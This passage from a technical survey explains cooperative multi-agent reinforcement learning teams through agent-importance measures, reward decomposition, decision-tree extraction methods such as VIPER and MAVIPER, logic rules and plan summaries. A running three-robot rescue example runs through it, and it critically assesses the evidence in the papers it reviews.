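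Removing a robot for the whole episode would include delayed effects. The losses are then 18, 18 and 6, which add up to 42, so they aren't shares of 18. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) removes agents one at a time like this for training, on the grounds that exact credits for all agents are intractable. This method also fails when one agent can replace another. If a fourth robot could take over from robot 1 at once, removing either one alone would cause no loss, and both would seem useless. Shapley's rule gives both some credit because it also measures what each adds to groups without the other.

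Mahjoub and colleagues nevertheless found strong correlations among their measure, Shapley values and each agent's own reward in foraging and warehouse tasks with four agents. The environments recorded individual rewards, but training used only the team's total. The correlations are less surprising because a warehouse robot earns its reward by delivering a shelf, so the robot that acts when the reward arrives usually did the preceding work too. In the rubble task, one robot's work earns a reward that another collects, and the measures give different results.

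They also used the measure to investigate why MAPPO, which usually does better than the simpler training method MAA2C, did worse in foraging in an earlier benchmark. The agents trained with MAA2C were more similar in importance, and Mahjoub and colleagues suggest that this explains their better result, because the agents' abilities and the food change randomly from episode to episode. That is plausible, but the even spread could also be a result of better training. Forcing MAPPO's agents to contribute more evenly and checking whether the team improves would help decide between these explanations.

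Mahjoub and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that does nothing still takes up space and the others can still see it. They also point out that some simulators have no "do nothing" action, and that copying a large simulator for every agent takes a lot of memory.

### Learning which agents the team can spare

An agent's importance can change from step to step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, measure it at each step with a method called EMAI. They keep the trained team fixed and train a second policy for each agent, which decides when to replace that agent's action with a random one. These second policies are trained to keep the team's expected reward close to its original value, with a small bonus for each action replaced, so they learn to randomise actions when doing so does little harm.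 An agent counts as important at a step if its second policy rarely randomises its action there.

EMAI needs a simulator to train in and access to the original networks' choices, but not to their weights. It can also find effects that appear several steps later, which a comparison of immediate rewards misses. EMAI would probably assign low importance to robot 3 at the corner if the robot could wander for a few steps and still reach the victim. The inspector would then learn that the team didn't need robot 3 to wait, but not why it waited.

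Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks from StarCraft, simulated football and navigation, with 500 episodes per experiment. At every step they randomised the action of the agent that each method marked as most important, then divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising a randomly chosen agent. A result of 2 would mean that the marked agent mattered twice as much as a random one. EMAI scored higher than three other methods in all seven tasks, by 11 to 118 per cent. In the largest task, with 27 agents, the other methods did little better than chance and sometimes worse.

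This test favours EMAI because it randomises actions, which is also how EMAI learns importance. Two further tests are more independent. In the first, Chen and colleagues added noise to the marked agent's observations. In a football counter-attack, this lowered the reward by 4.45 when EMAI chose the agent and by 3.45 when the best of the other methods did. In the second, they replaced the marked agent's action with one from a similar moment in a successful episode. In the same football task, this raised the reward by 1.44 with EMAI's choices and by 0.07 with those of the next best method. But in one navigation task, the improvement was 0.72 with a standard deviation of 1.11, so EMAI's lead there is much less certain.

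In the StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, EMAI marked the units on the flanks, which spread out early to surround the enemy. A viewer who watched only the units that were shooting would easily overlook them. Chen and colleagues also asked 36 people to compare the methods' markings in replays. Three quarters thought EMAI's markings matched intuition better, and 58 per cent found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy. But an explanation that matches intuition may just confirm what viewers already believed.

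Redundancy can make the markings arbitrary here too. If either of two robots could do a job, EMAI can randomise one as long as it leaves the other alone. Training may settle on randomising either one, and the inspector would see only the other marked as important. Repeating the training from several random starts would show whether the marking is stable.

### The evidence for MAGIC-MASK

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) also looks for important moments by randomising actions. Each agent has a network that determines when it follows the policy and when it acts at random. The method adds communication by having agents share lists of the states they found. The policies keep learning, so the method changes the agents it is supposed to explain and can't be used on a finished team without retraining that team.

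The reported results are impressive, with the best score on every measure in four environments. They don't hold up well on a close reading:

- The four competing methods have exactly the same scores for policy change in all four environments, 0.12, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.11. Such agreement between games as different as Connect 4 and motorway driving is very unlikely for real measurements.
- Maliha and Hougen say that a larger fall in reward after perturbation means a better explanation. They then say that MAGIC-MASK has the smallest fall, while their table shows the largest, at 15.0 to 16.2 per cent.
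- Their "fidelity between agents" measures how similarly the agents behave. It doesn't compare an explanation with what produced the behaviour.
- In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so the experiment contains no interaction to explain.
- The paper is inconsistent about which states are critical. In one place they are those where the agent acts at random, in another those where the network's output is high and the agent follows its policy.

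The masking network's main training target is an average output of 0.5, which the network can meet perfectly by outputting 0.5 in every state, without identifying any important ones. The pseudocode mentions an additional term for preserving reward, which could help, but the paper doesn't describe it in enough detail to tell how much.

Maliha and Hougen averaged results over three runs and did no user study, so their paper doesn't provide enough evidence to rely on having agents share information about important moments, though the idea may still be good.

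### Which part of the reward favoured an action

Contribution scores divide a result among agents. *Reward decomposition* instead divides the expected reward of one agent's choice among goals, using a separate value estimate for each named part of the reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses one network with shared lower layers and a separate output for each part. In a driving task, the agent learned about as well this way as with a single reward.

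Saulières describes two ways to present the estimates. A *reward difference explanation* subtracts the values of one action from those of another, part by part:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b).$$

Suppose the designers of the rescue team add penalties for energy use and wear. Compared with stepping away, lifting might score +3 for clearing, +1 for treatment, −2 for energy and −0.5 for wear for robot 1. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Clearing alone is enough, since it scores 3 and the disadvantages total 2.5. The explanation would then be "robot 1 lifts because of the reward for clearing the pile, despite the penalties for energy use and wear".

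That sentence describes the mechanism only if the agent chooses actions by adding up these same values, with no separate actor. Even then, the values are estimates and can be wrong. The designers also chose the names, so a value labelled "treatment" may depend on the east wall if victims were always next to that wall in training.

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies reward decomposition to a cooperative team. In a VDN team, this could give an inspector one value for each combination of robot, action and reward component. These local values don't support comparisons between robots, but the difference between two actions of the same robot is safer to interpret because any constant in that robot's values cancels out.

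The parts also don't show *when* the agent expects a reward. A value of 4 for treatment could mean a likely reward soon or a nearly certain one much later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the estimate by future time step instead. For robot 3, such a split could show whether it expects the reward of 6 three steps after stepping forward or ten.

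### Contribution, influence and the importance of an input

Robot 1 can contribute a lot to the team's reward without changing what any other robot does, and it can change another robot's action without adding any reward. SHAP measures a third quantity, the importance of an input feature.

In SHAP, the features take the place of the agents, and the network's output takes the place of the reward. Suppose robot 3's actor responds to two features, whether robot 1 is next to it and whether the cell ahead is free. When neither is true, robot 3 steps forward with probability 0.1. A free cell alone leaves the probability at 0.1, robot 1's presence alone raises it to 0.3, and both together raise it to 0.9. Robot 1's presence adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. The free cell gets the remaining 0.3 of the total increase of 0.8.

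As with absent agents, the analyst has to choose how to represent an absent feature. The usual method fills in values from other recorded moments, which can create observations that never occur, such as robot 1 standing in a cell marked as free. Large networks also require approximation, and Heuillet and colleagues warn that approximate and exact contributions can have opposite signs.

To measure *influence*, the inspector has to change what robot 1 does and see how robot 3's action probabilities change. If robot 1 takes another route and the cell ahead of robot 3 stays free, the probability of stepping forward falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Robot 1's choice of route therefore changes the probability by 0.8, although the SHAP value for its presence was only 0.5. This result also depends on which alternative route the inspector picks, because some might still pass the corner.

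| Quantity | What the inspector changes | What the inspector measures | Result for robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Whether robot 1 takes part | The team's reward | 8 of 18 |
| Influence on robot 3 | Robot 1's route | Robot 3's action probabilities | 0.8 |
| Importance of an input to robot 3 | "Robot 1 is next to me" in robot 3's observation | Robot 3's action probabilities | 0.5 |

The influence lines in MARLens, for instance, count input features with SHAP, so they belong in the last row despite their name. Influence can also serve as a training signal. According to Heuillet and colleagues, Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for actions that greatly changed what other agents did, and found that this improved coordination.

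Robots 1 and 2 show how far contribution and influence can differ. Robot 2's share of the reward is 8, but its arrival may have no influence on robot 1's decision to lift. Robot 1 can't see the other end of the pile, so this happens if it keeps lifting until something moves. Robot 1's meeting with robot 3 may make robot 3 set off at once but add nothing to the reward, if robot 3 would have reached the victim in time anyway.

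## Turning a policy into decision trees and rules

A decision tree small enough to read can describe the rule that robot 3 follows at the corner, which contribution and influence scores don't. But a tree fitted only to recordings of the network becomes unreliable as soon as it makes a mistake. If it moves the robot left where the network would have waited, the robot ends up somewhere the network never went. The tree has no examples from there, so it will probably make more mistakes.

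### Letting the tree act

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, solve this problem with a method called VIPER:

1. Let the trained network act, and collect the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
3. Fit a tree to the labelled states.
4. Let the tree act, and add the states it reaches to the collection, again with the network's actions as labels.
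5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and keep the tree that does best in a final test.

The loop comes from an older method, DAGGER. VIPER adds a weight for each state,

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the values of following the network's policy. The weight is what the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action once and then following the network again. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to this weight, so the tree sees more of the states where a mistake is expensive.

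When a network has no $Q$, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight is then large wherever the network makes one action much more probable than another, which may happen even when the choice hardly matters.

The weighting makes trees much smaller. In one test on the video game Pong, the input was seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967.

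### A tree that agrees 95 per cent of the time and fails

Suppose robot 1 makes 20 decisions in an episode. In 19 of them it walks or waits, and a wrong move reduces the team's reward by 0.2 on average because the robot usually still reaches the pile in time. In the remaining decision it has to lift. Robot 2 lifts only once and then leaves, so if robot 1 doesn't lift at that moment, the team loses the whole reward of 18.

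A tree that copies all the network's walking and waiting but never lifts agrees with it on 95 per cent of decisions, yet the team earns nothing. A tree that gets four of the walking steps wrong agrees on only 80 per cent, but the team earns about 17.2 on average. Someone who trusted the first tree because of its 95 per cent agreement would also wrongly conclude that robot 1 never lifts anything.

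VIPER's weights help by raising lifting's share of the training sample from 5 per cent to about 83 per cent. The 19 ordinary states have a total weight of 3.8, while the lifting state has a weight of 18.

Bastani and colleagues prove that agreement can even rank two policies in the wrong order. In their example, the best policy goes left along a corridor and turns down just before the end, where it earns a large reward. A policy that always goes left differs from the best policy only at the turn, but earns nothing. If a policy always goes right, it differs at nearly every step, yet the reward it earns at the other end is less than one point smaller than the best policy's.

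Good performance doesn't show that the tree works like the network either. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to check every permitted starting position and found one near the edge of the screen that the tree handles badly. From there, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network didn't fail there, so an inspector who took the tree for a description of the network would have wrongly reported this fault in the network.

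A tree that makes all the same choices as the policy may still use different information. The tree for signal B1 in MARLens, which tested only one of two roads, may have done this. The problem is more likely when the policy has memory. A tree that receives only robot 3's current view will use whatever correlates with having met robot 1, such as the number of steps so far, unless the inspector adds an input such as "has met robot 1".

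| Claim about the tree | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses the same actions | Compare choices in new episodes, and separately in the states with the highest weights | Choices in situations that the episodes didn't reach |
| It does the job as well | Let it control the robot and measure the reward | It may succeed in a different way |
| It uses the same information | Change one input at a time for both the tree and the network | The network may combine the inputs differently inside |

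### Why separate trees can break a team

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams in two ways. The simpler method, IVIPER, trains a tree for each agent separately. While robot 1's tree is being trained, robots 2 and 3 keep their networks, and the weights are calculated as if both robots act as those networks would.

Problems can arise when all the trees act together. A small tree has to leave out part of its agent's policy, and during training the other agents' networks may compensate for the omission. In the finished team, trees replace those networks, and two trees may have left out the same part, so neither can compensate for the other.

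Something like this happened in a game called physical deception, where two defenders must cover two targets at once to keep an adversary from learning which one is real. Milani and colleagues looked at which inputs the trees used and found that both IVIPER defenders relied mainly on the position of the real target. With the second method, MAVIPER, the two defenders usually concentrated on different targets.

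MAVIPER makes three changes. First, all the trees act together when the algorithm collects new states, so each tree's training data reflects the others' mistakes. Second, the algorithm grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Third, before adding a level to a tree, it predicts whether the finished trees will choose the right actions in each situation, and drops the situations where too many would fail. In a team of three, it keeps a situation only if it predicts that at least two trees will be right.

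The third change is to the weights. For agent $i$ and the joint observation $x$, the weight is

$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[Q_i(x, a_i^*, a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i})\right],$$

where $a_i^*$ is the network's action and the average runs over the actions $a_{-i}$ that the other agents might take. This can work against a team like the one in the rubble task. Robot 1's lift matters only if robot 2 lifts too, and lifting is one of robot 2's six actions. If all six count equally, the weight of 18 falls to 3.

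Milani and colleagues tested the methods in three simple games, with trees of depth 2, 4 and 6. They trained each kind of tree ten times and ran 100 test episodes. At depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders covered both targets in 76 to 79 per cent of episodes, depending on the adversary, compared with 32 to 34 per cent for IVIPER's defenders and 79 to 93 per cent for the original networks.

Cooperative navigation, in which three agents must cover three targets without colliding, gives the clearest evidence that coordination was the problem. IVIPER and MAVIPER did about equally well when one agent used a decision tree and the other two used neural networks, but MAVIPER did better at every tree depth when all three agents used trees.

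In the third game, two predators chased two faster prey. With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's predators caught network-controlled prey 1.37 times per episode, compared with 0.88 for IVIPER's predators and 2.54 for predators controlled by networks. At depths 2 and 6, the two tree methods' predators did about equally well.

The size of MAVIPER's advantage also depends on the measure. In physical deception with trees of depth 6, its defenders covered both targets clearly more often than those trained by IVIPER or plain imitation, but earned about the same reward. The reward depends partly on how well the adversary plays, so it is a poorer measure of the defenders' coordination.

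Milani and colleagues wanted trees that could replace the networks, so they measured the trees' success in the game rather than their agreement with the networks. For an inspector who wants to explain robot 1's existing network, IVIPER is safer than MAVIPER because it keeps the original networks as partners. MAVIPER fits robot 1's tree to partners that are also trees, and it discards situations that the trees can't handle, even though the networks may handle them well. Even with IVIPER, the inspector still has to check that the tree agrees with the network in the states that matter.

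### Trees that beat the network, and trees too large to read

MAVIPER is slow because it trains all the trees together. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster successor, HYDRAVIPER, which trains the trees separately but on the same examples. It weights each example by comparing the networks' joint action with the worst joint action the team could take. In the rubble task, this would keep the weight of the lift at 18.

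The comparison of the methods used trees of depth 4, which have at most 16 leaves. The traffic tasks simulate real roads in Cologne, with three signals, and Ingolstadt, with seven.

| Task | Measure | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Penalty, lower is better | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Physical deception | Defenders' reward, higher is better | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
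| Cologne | Queue length, lower is better | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt | Queue length, lower is better | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER did as well as MAVIPER in about a hundredth of the time (206 seconds instead of 21,189). MAVIPER had the longest queues in both cities, so its advantage in the small games doesn't extend to every kind of team.

In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees outperformed the networks they learned from, by more than the uncertainty in the results. That is a good reason to use the trees to control the traffic signals. But to do better, the trees must sometimes choose different actions from the networks, so they can't fully describe what the networks do.

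HYDRAVIPER's weights take a lot of computation for large teams because the algorithm has to go through every joint action, and the seven signals have 1,944 of them. Chen and colleagues divided the signals into two groups of neighbours, each with at most 72 joint actions, which cut the total running time by 20 per cent without lengthening the queues.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses much larger trees, which a computer can check even if a person can't read them. The trees imitate the policy networks of teams of five to seven simulated drones that exchange learned messages. Trees of depth 15 agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of actions in new samples, but each drone's tree had about 1,800 decision points.

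That level of agreement also depended on 50 features that Farooq and Iqbal designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the share of identical messages. Trees that received only the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observation agreed with the networks on 78.2 per cent of actions. The designed features help predict the networks' actions, but that doesn't show that the networks compute them.

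A model checker, which calculates the probability of events in a formal model, calculated a collision probability of 0.3 per cent for the tree-controlled drones, below the limit of 1 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal report that simulations of the original networks stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated safety figures. This is useful evidence, but their worst-case argument fails. For seven drones, they calculate a collision probability of 0.41 per cent, with a possible error of 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs. They conclude that the total stays well below 1 per cent, but the errors could add up to 1.68 points, which would bring it to 2.09 per cent. The simulated rate of 0.38 per cent is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the true probability is below the limit.

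### Rules from recorded actions

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* first defines a vocabulary for each task. For a warehouse robot, it covers what the robot is carrying and the direction and distance of shelves, goals and other robots. Each recorded step becomes an example for which the rules should give only the action the robot took. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits.

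The warehouse has two robots, which fetch requested shelves on an 11-by-10 grid. One learned rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Another is that it turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a goal lies to the east. Both make sense. A third is that it moves forward if it is carrying a requested shelf and the other robot is anywhere to the east within view. This could be coordination or a coincidence in the recordings, and we can't tell which from the rule alone.

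To find out how well the rules fit, the researchers calculate an *activation rate* for each action:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the robot took } a \text{ and the rules gave } a}{\text{times the robot took } a}.$$

The rate doesn't count false alarms. A rule that always gives "forward" would have a perfect rate for that action, even if the robot often did something else. An inspector should also calculate, for each action, how often the robot took it when the rules gave it.

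In the warehouse, the activation rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. This rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines it as a sum of the rates for single actions or single rules, which could exceed 100 per cent. But 30 per cent is low however it is interpreted, so these rules leave out most of what the robots do.

The rates for single actions are more useful. The rate for loading a shelf rose strongly during training, while the rates for movements hardly changed. The researchers suggest that movements are harder to capture because a robot can get the same result with different ones, such as turning left three times instead of right once. The loading rules also held up fairly well on recordings from a warehouse with 80 shelves instead of 32. An inspector could reasonably rely on the loading rules more than on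 the movement rules.

The rules also make it possible to compare agents. For a given situation, the *semantic distance* between two sets of rules is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\text{number of actions that both sets give}}{\text{number of actions that either set gives}}.$$

The distance between two sets of rules is 0 if both give the same actions and 1 if they have no actions in common. The warehouse robots' rules became more alike during training for every action except turning right. The researchers also tested a game with two defenders, an adversary and two landmarks, much like physical deception. The two defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as a defender's rules differed from the adversary's. The researchers think this is because each defender had learned to cover a different landmark. MAVIPER's trees also split the targets between the defenders, which makes this explanation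 more plausible.

The distances often kept changing after the team's reward levelled off, so a flat reward curve doesn't mean that the policies have settled. But these are distances between sets of rules, and where the rules fit poorly, the networks may differ more or less than the rules do. The main experiments also only compare the rules with recordings, without using them to control a robot, so they provide no evidence of how well the rules would perform.

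### Readable models or direct study of the network

Poupart and colleagues think researchers should spend less effort on readable models and more on *direct interpretability*, which means explaining a trained network without replacing it. Their readable models include both policies that people can read from the start and extracted trees, such as those made by VIPER, which the surveys would call post hoc explanations.

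Poupart and colleagues mainly argue that readable models don't scale. They say these models are often too rigid for complex tasks, lose performance and miss behaviour that emerges from the team, and that extracting them takes a lot of computation. They did no experiments, but some of the results above support them. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of only 3 nodes to balance a pole on a cart, but one of 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot, and the larger tree still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189). Nobody can read a tree of that size, or one with 1,800 decision points for each drone.

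How readable a policy can be depends at least as much on the task and its inputs as on the number of agents. In the traffic results, trees with at most 16 end points controlled seven signals better than the networks did, while a tree for a single running robot needed thousands of nodes.

Poupart and colleagues also make a practical argument that is harder to answer. Direct methods, including probes, work on the many teams of agents that already exist, whose developers may be unable or unwilling to change the networks' design.

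The best argument for readable models is that post hoc explanations can mislead. Poupart and colleagues accept this, citing known faults in saliency maps and counterfactual explanations and noting that direct methods often produce measures with little predictive power. Chen and colleagues add that feature importance highlights parts of the input without showing how the policy uses them. A tree that controls the robot avoids these problems because its tests are the computation that chooses the action.

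Readable models are also easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs in Pong could change before the policy chose another action. This took less than three seconds for a tree in each of five states. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) still call the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies a major barrier to deployment.

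Policies that are readable from the start also have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues note that training decision trees directly on reward tends to be unstable and give worse results. Logic-based policies need someone to supply the concepts. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes two attempts to get around this. EXPIL discovers some of the concepts itself, and BlendRL combines a logic policy with a neural one for situations where concepts are missing. BlendRL's neural part is no easier to read than any other network, so it needs to be studied directly too.

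For an inspector, the choice depends mostly on what controls the robots. If the developers can still choose the controller and a small tree performs well enough, they should use the tree, because anyone who can read it can see why each action was taken. If the network stays in control, the tree is only a hypothesis about the network, and the inspector has to test it.

With a readable tree for each of the three robots, an inspector would still have to work out the team's plan. Robot 1's tree might show that it lifts whenever it reaches the pile. But to learn why the lift succeeds, the inspector would have to trace robot 2's tree through the same episode and see that, by following it, robot 2 reaches the other end in time.

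## Summarising a team's plans and answering questions about them

A team's plan lists its tasks, which robots do each one, and in what order. Several methods extract plans from recorded episodes without using decision trees. Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng have developed this approach furthest, in three papers that build on earlier ways of summarising a single agent.

### Clips of important moments

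A few well-chosen clips can give a viewer a quick idea of how an agent behaves. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the clips by how much depends on the agent's choice. They measure the importance of a state as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the values of the best and the worst action. Their program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments it finds, each in a clip of 40 steps. The top five can be nearly identical, so a second version compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary. A less important but different moment can then keep its place.

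Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play for them. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the more varied clips helped people choose between the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison, they did much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their choice.

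Like Mishra and colleagues' criticality measure, these scores depend on the agent's own value estimates, so errors in those estimates affect the scores too. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents may act alike in the most important states, which makes their summaries look similar even if one agent is much better overall. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combines the clips with further information, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses them as a baseline for summaries in words.

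Clips of the rescue team would leave out much of its plan. If stepping early only slightly reduces robot 3's expected return, all its actions at the corner have similar values, and the clips will probably never show the waiting that puzzled the inspector. Each robot also has its own values, so the program would pick different moments for each one, and robot 3's clips might not include the lift.

### A graph of what the agent does next

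An *abstract policy graph* covers the whole recorded policy instead of a few moments. Topin and Veloso build this graph by grouping similar states into abstract states and drawing arrows between them, each with a probability (*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A reader can follow the arrows to predict what the agent will do several steps later.

Their algorithm first sorts the recorded states by the action the agent takes in them. It then splits the groups by yes-or-no features, always starting with the feature that matters most. For a feature $f$, the importance within a group is

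$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their shares of the group. Suppose that among the states in which robot 3 steps forward, half come after a meeting with robot 1. Their average value is 5, and that of the others is 2. The importance of the meeting is then 1.5 in size, and the algorithm splits the group if that exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. When no feature exceeds the threshold, it counts how often each group leads to each other group.

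Comparing the values of two states is a convenient way to test whether an agent treats them alike, but it can fail. For example, Robot 3 might step north towards the victim in one state and north towards the exit in another. If both states have a value of 4, the algorithm may merge them. Topin and Veloso note that users could substitute another measure.

The graph also assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the present one. Suppose robot 3 always waits eight steps at the corner, and all eight fall into one abstract state. One recorded step in eight leads out of that state, so the graph gives robot 3 a 1/8 probability of leaving at every step. This implies that robot 3 would still be waiting after eight steps in about a third of episodes. In fact it never is, so the graph hides the timer that an inspector would most like to find.

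### One chart for the team

In 2022, Boggess and colleagues adapted the idea to teams with a single joint policy. Their program groups the team's recorded situations into abstract states, using yes-or-no features that a person chooses, and counts the transitions between those states. They call the resulting graph *sound* because every arrow corresponds to at least one decision in the recordings.

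Even the three-robot graph was too large to read, so the summary uses only its most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. The program gives each arrow with probability $p$ a length of $-\log p$. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest one, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find. The program then keeps only the moments when a robot completes a task. For the rubble task, the chart would have a row for each robot and two columns. Robots 1 and 2 would share "rubble" in the first column, and robot 3 would have "victim" in the second.

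The most probable path may still be rare. In Boggess and colleagues' example, the path has eight states and so seven transitions. If each transition had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow that exact path in only 21 per cent of episodes. Many of the other paths might complete the tasks in the same order, but the chart doesn't show how many.

The counting also has to include how often the team chooses each action, and the paper doesn't make clear that it does. If the probabilities cover only where an action leads once the team takes it, the search will favour a rare action with a certain outcome over a common one with an uncertain outcome. An inspector can check this by counting how many recorded episodes match the chart.

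### Asking "when", "why not" and "what"

The chart doesn't show why the robots act when they do, so Boggess and colleagues also let users ask about particular actions. They started from the method in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) for describing a single robot's controller and answering people's questions about it.

To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 lift?", the program sorts the abstract states into those where the robots lift and those where they don't. Suppose the recordings contain four combinations.

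| Robot 1 at the pile | Robot 2 at the pile | Robot 3 at the corner | Robots 1 and 2 lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to shorten logical formulas, searches for the shortest condition that separates the two kinds of rows. The first two rows differ only in robot 3's position, so the algorithm removes that feature. The remaining condition is that robots 1 and 2 are both at the pile, and a template turns it into a sentence.

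The answer depends on what the recordings include. If robot 1 was never at the pile without robot 2, the third row is missing, and "robot 1 is at the pile" is enough to separate the remaining rows. Depending on how the program treats combinations that never occurred, it could then give this as the whole answer, even though the lift still needs robot 2.

To answer a "why not" query, the program compares the situation the user asks about with all the situations in which the robots do perform the action, and lists the differences. In one example, two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither of them detects it. For a "what" query, the program finds the states that fit the user's description and reports the most frequent relevant action.

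Hayes and Shah's method gave poor answers when applied directly to teams. When Boggess and colleagues asked when a flying robot rescues a victim, the answer included whether a ground robot had detected the fire or the obstacle, which was irrelevant, and omitted that the flying robot needs a partner. They therefore added a filter that keeps only the robots and features relevant to each task, and counts the action only where the necessary partners act too. The filter also saves time. With four search-and-rescue robots, the unfiltered program hadn't answered a "when" query after an hour, whereas the filtered one took 31 milliseconds. With 19 warehouse robots, the filtered program took about four seconds.

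The filter uses what people already know about the task. If an answer includes the fact that the flying robot needs a partner, this may be because someone gave the program that fact. Such an answer is useful to an operator who doesn't know the rules, but it's weak evidence about what the policy learned.

Filtering can also distort answers to "what" questions. Suppose robot 1 waits six steps at the pile for every time it lifts. If lifting is the only action the filter keeps as relevant, the answer will be that robot 1 is most likely to lift there, although it usually waits.

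The method assumes a joint policy with access to every robot's situation. If the robots are decentralised, an answer such as "robot 3 sets off when robots 1 and 2 have lifted" might describe the recordings perfectly but refer to information that was unavailable to robot 3.

### Checking a plan that the user proposes

A user who sees the team's plan may wonder why the robots don't do the tasks in another order. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) let the user propose a sequence of tasks and specify which robots do each one. Their method then checks whether the policy ever carries out that sequence. If the user leaves a task out, the robots may do it at any time.

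The program translates a proposal with tasks $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ into the formula

$$P_{>0}[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond \cdots))].$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and". The formula is true if, with some probability above zero, the team completes the first task, later the second, and so on. A model checker searches the graph for a path that fits. If there is one, the user gets the answer "yes".

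If there isn't, there may just be too few recordings. The program therefore restarts the policy from recorded situations that already agree with much of the proposal, adds what happens next to the graph, and checks again. In the experiments, it did this ten times, for at most 50 steps each time.

If the proposal still fails, the program explains and repairs it one task at a time. In an example from Boggess and colleagues, the user wants robots I and II to remove an obstacle, then robot I to rescue a victim, and finally robots II and III to fight a fire.

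1. The program finds the first task that fails, which is removing the obstacle. It compares the states where the team completes this task with the others, using the same algorithm as before. The explanation is that the robots must fight the fire before they can remove the obstacle.
2. It moves the fire to the front of the proposal and checks again. Now the rescue fails, because robot I needs help from robot III.
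3. It adds robot III to the rescue. The graph contains a path that fits this version, so the program stops and reports both reasons.

A "yes" means only that the plan is possible, even if the team follows it just once in a thousand episodes. A "yes" can also be wrong. Boggess and colleagues try to prove that it is always right, on the grounds that every arrow in the graph comes from a real decision, but a path can join arrows from different episodes. Suppose the rescue team also has to close a gas valve and put out a fire. In one episode, it closes the valve, puts out the fire and clears the rubble, but runs out of time. In another, it puts out the fire first, then closes the valve, clears the rubble and treats the victim. After clearing the rubble, the team has completed the same tasks in both episodes, so the graph merges the two situations. The graph then contains a path from valve to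 fire to rubble to victim, which never happened and may be impossible in the time available. The safest check is to have the program produce a complete episode that fits the proposal.

A "no" is even less certain because it depends on how many episodes the program sampled, so Boggess and colleagues claim only a high probability. The word "must" in the explanations can also mislead. In the recordings, the team always fought the fire before removing the obstacle, but this could be because the task requires that order or because the team just learned to do it that way.

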